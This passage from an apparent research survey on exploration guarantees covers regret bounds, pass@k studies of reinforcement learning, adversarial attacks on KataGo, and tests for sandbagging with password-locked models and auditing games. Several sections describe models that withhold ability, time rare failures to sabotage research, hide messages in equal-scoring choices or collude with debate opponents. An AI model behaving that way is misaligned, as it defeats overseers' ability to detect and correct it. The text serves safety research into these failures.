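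The square root comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. If the loss function is convex, and so has no false optima, gradient descent provably keeps the sum within a multiple of √T. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold for them when the comparison is with the best model that training can find. A model that withheld good behaviour during retraining would undermine this argument, so developers need an exploration guarantee throughout deployment as well as at the end of the first training run.

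The bound also assumes a perfect objective. Debate leaves an error rate of ε′ even at equilibrium, so Buhl and colleagues give a second version with an extra term, O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The table shows both terms for ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, without constants:

| Decisions, T | Loss while learning, ρk√T | Loss from remaining errors, ρε′T | Most that could be lost, ρT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
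| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

The bound is uninformative after 10,000 decisions because it permits the loss of everything. After 10 billion decisions, it permits a loss of about 1%, nearly all of it from errors that more training of the same kind would not remove. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is useless for any T.

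### Rare failures

Suppose the best policy earns the highest possible reward on every question, and each mistake lowers the reward by at least m. If a model's suboptimality gap is g, it can make mistakes on at most a fraction g/m of questions. With g = 0.001 and m = 0.5, that is 0.2%, or 2,000 mistakes in a million answers. If some mistakes lower the reward by only 0.01, a model with the same gap can make mistakes on up to 10% of questions. A bound on forgone reward therefore usefully limits bad behaviour only if the reward function penalises bad behaviour heavily enough.

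The bound also does not specify which questions the model gets wrong. UK AISI's May 2025 research agenda points out that learning theory normally treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that can control when it fails.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run with an error rate of 0.1%, so it averages one bad action per run, and it needs five bad actions to sabotage a paper. If the errors are random and independent, only about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But an agent that chooses when to take bad actions could take none in four runs out of five and five in the other. It would sabotage 20% of the papers with the same average error rate.

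Buhl and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that every error does as much harm as possible. They also reset the datacentre between runs so that errors can't build up across runs, although they acknowledge that copies of the same model might still coordinate. They call the rest of the calculation straightforward, which it is if the error rate holds within every run, but an average over many runs doesn't guarantee that.

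Sampling is unlikely to expose very rare failures. A model that withholds its best answer on one question in 100,000 forgoes at most 0.00001 in expected reward. If it succeeds about half the time, estimating its average reward to that precision would take roughly 10 billion scored responses. Developers would still have to find out what the best policy earns.

A model may also forgo no reward in training and behave differently later. *Misalignment and strategic underperformance* describes the usual worry about scheming, which is that a model performs as well as an aligned one without being aligned. Such a model's suboptimality gap in training could be zero. Buhl and colleagues respond with continued training, which would penalise the new behaviour once it appeared. If correction were delayed by 100 decisions, the model could make about 100 bad ones first. That may be acceptable for a research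 assistant whose individual decisions matter little, but not for a system that could do irreparable damage with a single decision.

A bound on average forgone reward can substitute for a test for scheming only if no small set of decisions matters much. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings. They suggest applying the debate process to candidate actions before the system carries any out, which would help with the third claim but wouldn't fully repair the fourth. They also think the errors human judges miss might tend to be the less serious ones. This would be reassuring if errors were accidental, but a model that looked for weaknesses in the judges' understanding might find serious errors that they would miss.

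### Harm without any loss of reward

A model with a suboptimality gap of zero on every question still has some freedom, because many answers can earn the same reward. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) discusses this problem. For example, a model could write code that passes every check but contains a subtle security weakness. It could also hide information in its choices. If a program has 300 places where two options score equally well, the model can encode a 300-bit message in it without losing any reward.

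Their main example is an AI adviser that gives sound suggestions about experiments but never mentions something the researchers have overlooked. A commenter replies that this is ordinary underperformance, because advice that mentioned the oversight would score higher if the judge could recognise its importance. The reply is persuasive for that example and helps show where the exploration guarantee stops applying. Staying silent forgoes reward when a debater could point out the problem and convince the judge, so the guarantee covers those cases. But no reward is forgone if the judge wouldn't recognise the problem even after a good explanation.

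Pfau and Irving propose a game to limit this freedom. One model, Bob, secretly chooses a test for some kind of bad output. Another, Alice, writes an answer without seeing the test. If the test flags her answer, Bob wins by writing one that passes and scores about as well. Alice does best by varying her answers across the high-scoring options, which makes it harder for her to pursue one hidden aim consistently. The modest initial goal is for at most half of her outputs to be bad, assuming every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. Pfau and Irving also warn that Alice and Bob might collude by exploration hacking, so the game would need its own exploration guarantee.

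### From a gap to a list of problems

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust exploration guarantees a major gap in their argument. They list some early ideas, including second searches and methods that examine the network's internals, and expect that new techniques for examining internals will be necessary. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk given a few weeks earlier, Pfau (2025) discussed using learning theory to find training methods that come with evidence against exploration hacking, and said that researchers were "pretty far from such results".

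The institute uses the safety case to divide the gap into problems that specialists can work on separately. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks researchers to build models that deliberately exploration hack, so that others can test countermeasures on them. It also asks whether rewarding varied output or penalising drift could prevent exploration hacking without making training much less efficient. Other problems include measuring how much exploration a model is withholding and finding out whether a stronger debate opponent could exploit this.

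UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers the parts of the argument that would remain even if no model ever withheld anything. One problem is whether theory can be used to detect that a model has stopped at a local optimum, which would bear directly on the first claim of the safety case. Another is how to restrict what a system can do in the fraction ε of cases where it still fails. A third is how to bound the greatest harm those failures could cause in terms of an adversary's influence over them, since a typing error in a hospital discharge note and a recommendation of 100 times the correct dose may each count as one mistake.

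UK AISI has since chosen 60 projects to fund from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. The institute and its partners have made £27 million available for alignment research as a whole, not just for exploration guarantees.

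## Does training reach solutions the base model almost never produces?

If training only re-weights responses that the base model already produces at a detectable rate, developers can treat the share of problems the base model solves within perhaps 1,024 tries as a ceiling on what training will reach. If training can go further, the ceiling is too low and an exploration guarantee based on it fails.

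Training could reach solutions the base model almost never produces because the policy changes as it learns. Suppose a model picks the right next step 5% of the time. On average, it solves a two-step problem once in 400 tries and a four-step problem once in 160,000, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly not include a correct solution to the four-step problem. But if practice on two-step problems raises the chance of each right step to 90%, and the improvement carries over, the model will solve the four-step problem 66% of the time. Researchers disagree about how often something like this happens in language models.

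### The pass@k test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with k as high as 1,024. Their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Base models also overtook trained ones on coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck, and on problems that include images.

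On the AIME 2024 contest, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

Distillation trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, the distilled model beat its base model at every k, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller network could therefore represent better policies than reinforcement learning had found.

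These results support the idea that sampling the base model shows roughly what ordinary training will find, but not that training finds all of it. When Yue and colleagues trained one model with six algorithms, each version's single-try score ended more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if the base model's range limits what training can reach, those runs ended far below that limit.

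### Problems gained and problems lost

A fall in average pass@k can hide new solutions if the model loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore tracked individual problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). Of 976 held-out problems, the base model failed to solve 265 in 256 tries. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 within 256 tries. By epoch 20, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

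Some of the gains are certainly noise. If a problem's success rate never changes and two batches of 256 samples contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. If they contain five, all five will fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. Only three of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2, and three of the 38 at epoch 20, had five or more correct responses.

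The base model's results suggest roughly how many gains to expect from chance. When its samples were doubled from 128 to 256, it solved about 38 more problems on the same benchmarks, although under a more lenient rule for reading answers. Another 256 samples from the base model would probably add a few dozen. The 38 gains at epoch 20 are about what resampling alone might produce, while the 70 at epoch 2 are probably too many to explain that way. But some of the early gains may come from learning to present answers in the format the checker accepts, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues regard as part of what models learn in short training runs.

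The losses are much harder to attribute to chance. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times each. If nothing had changed, gains and losses of that size would be about equally common, but there were only three such gains. Most of the decline also came late in training. On two of the benchmarks, the average single-try score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

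### New solutions or another draw?

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to look for gains directly. They collected 181 high-school competition problems that at least one of a group of small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then gave trained models 1,024 attempts at the problems their own base models had failed:

| Trained model | Method | Failed by base model | Solved after training |
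|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron v1, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron v2, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The two methods started from different base models, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that models of this size can learn many solutions that current reinforcement learning doesn't find.

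The smaller percentages may not be real gains. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 tries on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 1,024. A benchmark made of problems the base model failed will include some like this, so the base model would also score above zero on a second set of attempts. Without that second set as a control, a gain of 5% or 10% is weak evidence of new ability. Skywork's 21% is harder to explain this way.

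*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. It counts a win when one model in a pair solves a problem that the other gets wrong in all eight of its tries. On the main physics set, 18 of the trained models had 128 wins in total over their starting models, which had 153 wins over them. Once the starting models' wins are subtracted, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the single-try score on any of four problem sets.

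Yang then examined 121 of the trained models' wins. The starting models solved 87 of those problems within 56 more samples. Another 22 wins did not recur when Yang regenerated the responses, and nine were due to the form of the answer, which left only three. All the starting models already reasoned at length, and distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to add.

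### Where coverage grew

Training sometimes increases coverage. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and found that its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task outside the training data, while its single-try score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. On most mathematics benchmarks, however, its pass@1024 fell.

This gain doesn't require a new kind of solution. If a model solves a problem once in 4,000 tries, its pass@1024 on that problem is 23%. Making the same solution ten times as common raises the figure to 92%. Cheng and colleagues study a simplified model where the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that reinforcement learning can widen coverage by strengthening rare strategies that the new task needs, or narrow it by suppressing them.

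They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one coding question, all of the base model's responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. But 16 responses are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy the base model uses 17% of the time has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of them.

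In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the pass@k test on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while the single-try score kept climbing. They call these phases discovery and sharpening. In the same stage, they raised the permitted response length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so some of the early rise may come from learning to use longer responses. They still describe what the model learned in pre-training as a "rigid upper bound" on reinforcement learning.

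The clearest counterexample comes from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the pattern of colours on their tapes. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a programming task with a new syntax and new puzzles, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A typical task is to accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each.

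Training with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, because no program earned the reward. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs passed every test.
2. They switched to a reward only for passing every test. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose quickly to nearly 100%.

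The 450 flat steps produced about 346,000 programs, at 768 responses per step. Even if only one in 10,000 had been correct, the second stage would have had about 35 correct programs to reinforce. The first stage seems to have made complete solutions common enough to turn up in the second stage, though it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles.

The base model's score of zero was far from the limit of what training could reach. As in Clay and colleagues' experiments with partial credit, that limit depended on the reward as well as the base model. For reinforcement learning with a plain checker on familiar mathematics, most of the evidence still favours the view that training re-weights solutions the base model already produces.

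### Component skills and whole solutions

Qu argues that the studies disagree partly because their models started in different conditions. Yue and colleagues' results mostly concern models that already produced whole solutions, which training then amplified. The Manufactoria puzzles look more like a problem of combining skills the model already had, since partial credit and practice were enough for it to start finding whole solutions.

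Qu's experiments test this with two simple operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Supervised training first taught three small models to do each operation almost perfectly on its own. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, including both kinds. Some copies of the models also saw 100 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@64 on 150 test problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

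| Model | Separate operations only | With 100 combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% |

Having the component skills was therefore not enough for two of the three models. Gemma improved because it could already solve a few of the training problems. In 64 tries each, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once. At that rate, a 150-problem test set would show no successes about 64% of the time. Sampling the training problems would therefore have correctly predicted that Gemma would improve, while its pass@64 of zero on the test set did not.

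Sampling whole solutions is still important despite these results. Component skills help explain how a small intervention, such as 100 examples, can make those solutions common enough for training to use. But Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the skills separately improves forecasts. In one variant, models that almost always failed the second operation on its own still learned to use it within longer solutions, so a separate test can miss a skill that the model has.

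### Methods that widen the search

A curriculum orders training so that the model practises problems near the limit of what it can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find that limit, provides guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond it, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both the single-try score and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Training can therefore move the limit, but the teacher may have supplied the new solutions, so the result is weaker evidence about what a model can discover on its own.

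Chen, Zheng and colleagues shift training toward problems the model fails, without using a teacher. Their method draws eight responses to each problem, gives the most weight to problems where all eight fail, and ignores those where at least half succeed. When every response fails, GRPO makes no update, but this method makes the wrong responses less likely, which moves probability to all other possible responses.

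On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The gain is only three of the benchmark's 30 problems, and it comes from a single training run. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. The method seems better at preventing drops in pass@256 than at finding new solutions. Its single-try accuracy is also somewhat lower than that of the best alternatives.

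Another approach rewards a set of responses if any of them is correct. Suppose each of two methods solves a different half of the problems, and the model can't predict which one will work. A policy that always uses the first method solves half the problems, however many tries it gets. A policy that picks a method at random on each try has the same single-try success rate but solves 99.6% of problems within eight tries. Ordinary training rewards the two policies equally, while rewarding the whole set strongly favours the second.

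Under such a reward, the benefit of raising a problem's success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), where k is the size of the set. With k = 16, this is about 13.8 when p is 1% and 0.0005 when p is 50%, so training concentrates on rare successes. But a set with no correct response still receives no reward, so rewarding sets can protect and strengthen rare solutions only once the model has produced one.

Exploration bonuses address that problem by rewarding unusual responses. Counting how often each response has appeared doesn't help when nearly every response is a new string, so the bonus can instead use the network's internal representation, a list of numbers that summarises the response. A response gets a large bonus if its representation differs from those of earlier responses in a direction they didn't cover. SpannerSampling, the algorithm from Foster and colleagues, uses a similar rule to select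 which responses to score. The bonus can favour a new proof method over a rewording of an old one, but only if the representation distinguishes them. It can also reward unusual nonsense, so the checker is still needed to determine which responses to reinforce.

### What pass@k can't show

A correct final answer may be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME problems, after leaving out an ambiguous case. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes in these small samples.

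The evaluator's sampling settings can also hide solutions. Yue and colleagues evaluated models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 1% when another token has 99%. Training at a temperature of 1, as in their own runs, would sample that token about once in 100 tries, but it would never appear under the evaluation settings, however large k was. Measuring what training could find therefore requires using the same sampling settings as training.

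A limit on response length can have a similar effect. Yang selected physics problems on which trained models did better than the starting models when responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%, which suggests that the trained models had done better mostly because they finished within the shorter limit more often.

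Small benchmarks make crossovers easy to overinterpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3% on 30 problems, a drop from 20 solved problems to 19. It concludes from this difference of one problem that the base model could solve more problems.

A perfect measurement of pass@k can't separate rare solutions from impossible ones, because even random text would eventually include a correct proof. An exploration guarantee depends on whether a solution is common enough for training to find, or can become common enough during training.

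### An experiment that could settle it

For a given model and task, developers could answer the question with an experiment that combines the best parts of these studies:

1. Choose 200 problems with answers that are hard to guess. Keep them out of training, but train on problems of the same kind, including easier ones.
2. Draw 10,000 responses to each from the base model, with the sampling settings used in training and enough tokens to finish. Set aside the problems with no correct response.
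3. Draw another 10,000 responses to each of those problems from the base model. The number it now solves shows how many gains to expect from chance.
4. Train several copies without a teacher. Use the plain checker for some, and partial credit or a curriculum for others.
5. Draw 10,000 responses to each of the same problems from every trained copy, and check the reasoning in the correct ones.

The base model would produce at most four million responses, compared with about 15 million in Khatri and colleagues' largest training run. Suppose the base model fails a problem in all 20,000 tries, while a trained copy solves it in at least 1% of its tries. We could then be 95% confident that the base model's success rate is below about 0.015%, so training would have made success at least 60 times as common. Finding several such problems across repeated training runs would show that a ceiling based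 on 10,000 samples is too low.

Developers could then estimate how rarely the base model produces the solution. Qu suggests giving the base model the opening steps of a known solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. Multiplying that rate by the probability that the model writes the opening gives a lower bound on its success rate. For example, if the base model writes a certain opening once in ten million tries and then finishes correctly 40% of the time, it solves the problem that way about once in 25 million tries. Other openings may also work, so developers would need to try several.

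If the expected total is still far below one success in the whole training run, training probably had to make the solution more likely before it could sample and reinforce it, for instance by learning from easier problems. If no trained copy solves more of the problems than the second draw from the base model did, what the base model solves under heavy sampling is a reasonable ceiling for the training methods in the experiment. A new method would need its own test, since changing the reward on the Manufactoria puzzles took the same model from solving none of them to solving nearly all.

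## Can a second search, or the network's internals, check the first?

A developer who suspects that training missed a high-reward policy can search for one with a different method. Finding a single policy that clearly earns more reward proves that training had not exhausted the high-reward options. If the second search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a better policy if one existed.

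Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that training missed a lot of reward. If a check that would find the missing reward 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4%. If the check would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%. Repeating the weak check ten times helps little if it fails for the same reason each time.

### Sampling from a trusted model

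In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying best-of-n to a trusted model, one that the developers have good reason to think isn't withholding anything, usually because it is too weak to plan to. The best policy could give any rewarded response that the trusted model finds, so the trusted model's average best-of-n reward is a lower bound on what the best policy could earn.

Suppose a checker scores answers to 2,000 problems. The trained model gets 64% right in one try. The trusted model gets 30% right in one try, but finds a correct answer to 72% of the problems within 256 tries. The trained model's suboptimality gap is then at least 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

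Comparing averages can miss problems that the trusted model solves and the trained model doesn't. If the trained model always solves 1,600 of the 2,000 problems and never solves the other 400, it averages 80% to the trusted model's 72%. But if the trusted model solves 120 of those 400, a policy that combined their successes would solve 86%.

Yue and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves single-try scores far below the base model's pass@256, so falling short of best-of-256 is normal and doesn't show that the trained model is withholding anything. Buhl and colleagues want to use the trusted model's results to estimate how much exploration to expect from a model with more training. That estimate requires knowing how many of the solutions a model finds in 256 tries it can usually find in one try after training.

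Finding no gap is weak evidence when the trained model is much more capable than the trusted one. Best-of-n makes any particular response at most n times as likely. If the trusted model would write a certain proof once in ten million tries, best-of-256 would produce it at most once in about 39,000 runs. A capable model could withhold every solution that is too hard for the trusted model, and this check would rarely find any of them.

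Sampling on this scale also takes a lot of compute, since 256 tries at each of a million problems would require 256 million responses. UK AISI suggests training an exploration predictor, a model that estimates how much reward further exploration would add. Developers could measure the gain from best-of-256 on 10,000 problems, train the predictor on the results, and apply it to the rest, using about 1% of the compute. But if no search found the better solution to a training problem, the predictor would be trained to predict no gain on that problem. It could reduce the compute a search needs, but developers could not rely on it to detect a kind of behaviour that the original search always missed. UK AISI lists both methods as open research problems.

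### Training against a frozen player

In a game between two models, developers can freeze one and keep training the other against it. If the frozen player's reward falls, the other player could have earned more, so the pair was not at an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest this test for their debate game.

For example, suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always choose rock, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Every game is a draw, so each player earns 0.5. If we freeze one player and train the other, the trained player learns to choose paper and wins every game. The frozen player's reward falls to 0, whereas a player that chose each move with equal probability would still average 0.5.

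The best-known result of this kind concerns KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary to beat it. They started the adversary from a random network, partly to encourage exploration, and trained it against early versions of KataGo before stronger ones. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead.

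Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second round of training, against the repaired program, used 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary's wins prove that KataGo was far from an equilibrium, but it loses to human amateurs, so nobody would want to use it in KataGo's place.

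KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of that defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness in KataGo and KataGo trained against it. In the table, the first four results are from Wang and colleagues and the last four are from Tseng and colleagues. Visits are the positions KataGo examines before each move, and more visits make it harder to beat.

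| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring adversary | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Ring adversary | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | Ring adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | New adversary with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
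| May 2024, trained on rings | Ring adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The 0% in the third row would have been misleading on its own. KataGo had learned to beat one adversary, but more training against the new version soon produced an adversary that could win again. The newly trained adversary in the last row took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. Ring attacks also beat a strong Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a different network design, a vision transformer. They suspect that training only by self-play discourages exploration.

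Their nine rounds also show how a negative result can be wrong. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. The ninth adversary could beat all the versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck at local optima. A developer who had stopped after one of those three rounds might have wrongly decided that the defence was working.

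A failed attack is therefore evidence about how much effort it takes to beat the policy. It shows that adversaries trained with a particular method and amount of compute did not win more than a certain share of games. That could still be useful if the compute budget were large and several independent attempts had failed.

The test would be harder to run on debate. A random network can learn to place stones on a board, but it would take far too long to learn to argue in English. The second debater would have to start from a language model, and if that were a copy of the frozen one, the two might share blind spots or collude. An unrelated model would reduce this risk. A fall in the frozen debater's reward could also mean that its opponent had learned to mislead the judge, so the developers would have to read the winning arguments.

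### Learning from correct examples

Supervised training on correct examples doesn't require the model to find the high-reward behaviour itself. If training on a handful of examples greatly raises the model's score on new problems, reinforcement learning missed a better policy that the network could represent. The model probably already had most of the ability, because a few examples can't teach much.

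In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this on abilities they had hidden themselves. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

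When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed well below the level reached with the password, no matter how many examples were used. In a small artificial task, models trained to hide the ability from the start needed two to four times as much data as models trained to hide it later.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics. Without the password, the model imitated a model that almost never solved a mathematics problem, so it produced few correct answers to reinforce.

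Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test with two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing. The other team had to identify those that did. After 160 hours of work without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 hours in which it could train them, and got two right.

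Training on a single correct example from the task where it underperformed restored each sandbagging model's full ability. The investigators caught one model this way, but they ran out of time before they could train the other on the computer-security task, the only one where it underperformed. Examples from other tasks had no effect on that model's security score. After the game, training on an example from the security task raised the score by about 35 percentage points.

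Most of the investigators' remaining trouble came from models that weren't hiding anything. They wrongly continued to suspect one honest model because a single example raised its score on difficult science questions by ten points. This was a false alarm about sandbagging, but it would be valid evidence against an exploration guarantee, since a ten-point gain on new problems shows that the model had reward left to earn, whatever the reason.

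The size of an improvement can also be misleading. The 35-point rise on the security task was much larger than the 13 points the model had been hiding, so the example must have improved the model in other ways too. In noughts and crosses, many models rose to nearly 100% after one example because their opponent always played the same moves, so they could copy the winning game. Developers who want to know how much general skill a model failed to learn in training therefore need test problems that it can't solve by copying.

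The main weakness of this check is that somebody has to know how to do the task. Experts can write good proofs for problems they can solve, but a model may be able to solve harder ones or use a method nobody has thought of. If the examples stop raising the model's score, the developers learn only that those examples no longer help.

### Looking at nearby networks

A network's internals might show that a small change to its parameters would produce better behaviour, before anyone has seen that behaviour. In his talk on safety cases, Pfau suggested using singular learning theory, which studies how a network's performance changes as its parameters vary around a trained solution. If reward stayed at its plateau under all the perturbations that the theory identified as important, that might be evidence that exploration hacking had not caused training to stop.

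Buhl and colleagues propose a related test based on susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how much some behaviour would change if a particular training example counted for slightly more. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), defines it as

χ_z(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L],

where φ is the behaviour, expressed as a number, ℓ_z is the network's loss on example z, and L is its average loss on all the examples. The covariance is taken over networks close to the trained one, with more weight on those that fit the data well.

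Suppose φ is average reward, and four nearby networks earn 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. Compared with their average losses, their losses on example z are 0.2 lower, 0.1 lower, 0.1 higher and 0.2 higher, respectively. The networks that do better on z also earn more reward. The covariance is −0.0125, so the susceptibility is +0.0125, and giving z more weight should raise reward. A researcher can calculate the susceptibility for every example from the same sample of networks, without retraining for each one.

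Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. If a model is withholding an ability, a small change in its training data might increase its reward sharply. *Structural Inference* (2025), the work they cite for the method, used susceptibilities to study the internal structure of small language models.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet have since used susceptibilities on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, and it often favours long, heavily formatted answers even when a plainer one is better. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs, changed how much each pair counted, and trained the model again.

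Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. Both changes were intended, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in a model with 27 billion parameters, without any new calculation. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can predict the direction in which a change in the data will move a large network's behaviour.

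The predictions were less reliable in detail. On one group of safety questions, accuracy on the easy comparisons fell by 44 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with another experiment, but only after the drop had appeared. They also had to choose the strength of the change by trial and error, because the theory describes very small changes and theirs was large.

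Debiasing is an easier problem than finding missed reward. The reward model's training data already contained the pairs that would correct it, whereas a policy that has never tried a behaviour has no data on it. The developers would have to add likely examples of high-reward behaviour themselves, and if they had good ones they could train the policy on them directly. The calculation also covers only networks close to the current one. In Hsu and colleagues' example with two reward peaks, a policy settled on the lower peak would pass a test that never sampled as far as the higher one. The method seems more promising for finding an ability that a model is suppressing, since a small change to the parameters may be enough to make it appear.

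Sampling the nearby networks is also difficult in practice. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) reports that its researchers judged whether the sampling had settled mainly by looking at plots of the loss. This is reasonable for exploratory research, but an exploration guarantee would need a known limit on the error.

### Why a simple policy can persist

Singular learning theory also offers an explanation of plateaus. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings. It prefers policies with a small value of

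nG + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes seen, G is the suboptimality gap relative to the best policy the network can represent, and λ measures complexity. A policy has a low λ if a large region of parameter settings produces something close to it.

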